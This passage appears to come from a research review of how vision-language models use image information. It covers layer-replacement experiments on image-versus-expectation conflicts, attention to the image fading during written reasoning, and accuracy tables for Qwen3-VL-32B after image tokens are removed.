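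*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) offers a better test, using pictures that conflict with what a model would expect. It found visual information in the hidden states whether or not the answer followed the picture. Across nine models, replacing the states of all tokens at one layer changed 60% to 84% of outputs from the visual answer to the expected one, while replacing only those of the text tokens changed 0% to 2%. The intervention never changed the expected answer to the visual one. The study therefore shows that the models used this layer when they answered from the picture, but not how to make them use the visual information when they answered from expectation.

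Xu and colleagues' comparison of probes with state replacement also needs some caution, because it uses only 18 to 25 pairs of pictures per model for three of their four single judgements.

A clear effect on one token may not carry over to a written answer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) changed a direction in the hidden state associated with visual attributes such as an object's position. In the Janus model, this strongly shifted the immediate choice of answer, but the written answers seemed to depend on a different pathway.

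### How long the image matters

In the largest test of continued access to the image, Sammani and Deligiannis measured attention in eight models as the models wrote out their reasoning (*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, November 2026). Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text grew. Attention to the image was strongest in intermediate layers.

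They then removed all image tokens, either after the model had written a certain number of tokens or from the last layers throughout generation. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. WeMath contains mathematics problems and LogicVista contains logic puzzles.

| Image tokens removed | WeMath | LogicVista | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.3 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 75.7 |
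| After 50 written tokens | 67.6 | 27.9 | 56.9 | 74.2 |
| After 100 | 70.3 | 35.5 | 60.8 | 75.5 |
| After 200 | 73.6 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 75.6 |
| After 300 | 73.9 | 47.5 | 61.8 | 75.6 |
| From the last 5 layers | 74.5 | 51.1 | 59.1 | 75.7 |
| From the last 10 layers | 74.3 | 49.1 | 60.1 | 73.6 |
| From the last 15 layers | 53.9 | 25.7 | 50.3 | 69.3 |

A model can still need the image after its attention to it has peaked. The peak has largely passed after 50 tokens, yet removing the image then nearly halves the score on LogicVista. Removing it after 300 tokens still lowers the score by about 4 points. Osaka and colleagues found that in colour counting, the loss was already small after 64 tokens. Both results make sense if the model needs the image until it has written down the details it will use. Listing six or seven colours takes a few dozen tokens, whereas a logic puzzle may require a different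 detail at each step.

Some of the recovery at later removal points is due to short answers. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote only 109 tokens on average, so removing the image after 200 tokens could not affect most of its answers. The nearly constant scores in that column are therefore weak evidence about whether a longer answer would still need the image. Sammani and Deligiannis treat about 200 tokens as a good general point for removing the image, but the LogicVista results show that the right point depends on the task.

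The results for depth agree well with the knockout experiments. Removing image tokens from the last 10 layers of Qwen3-VL-32B lowered its WeMath score only slightly, but removing them from the last 15 lowered it by about 20 points, so the model still depended on the image at around 80% of its depth. The first version of Osaka and colleagues' study had placed the boundary for colour counting with chain of thought in Qwen2.5-VL-32B at layer 52 of 64, or 81%. However, removing image tokens from a layer makes them unavailable to both the question tokens and the generated tokens, so the Qwen3-VL-32B experiment cannot show which of these depended on them there.

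Earlier studies also found that attention to the image fades. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025), it dropped markedly after the model had written about 20% of its tokens. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that the text tokens take in visual information early and that later steps rely on the information stored there. That would explain why Osaka and colleagues could give a model the same words twice and get different results, depending on what visual information had reached the question tokens.

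A model may also stop using an image that could still help it. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reinserted the image at regular intervals during the reasoning. Attention to the image rose sharply each time, and accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. A small loss in accuracy after removing the image therefore shows that the model was no longer relying on it much, but another look might still have corrected a mistake.
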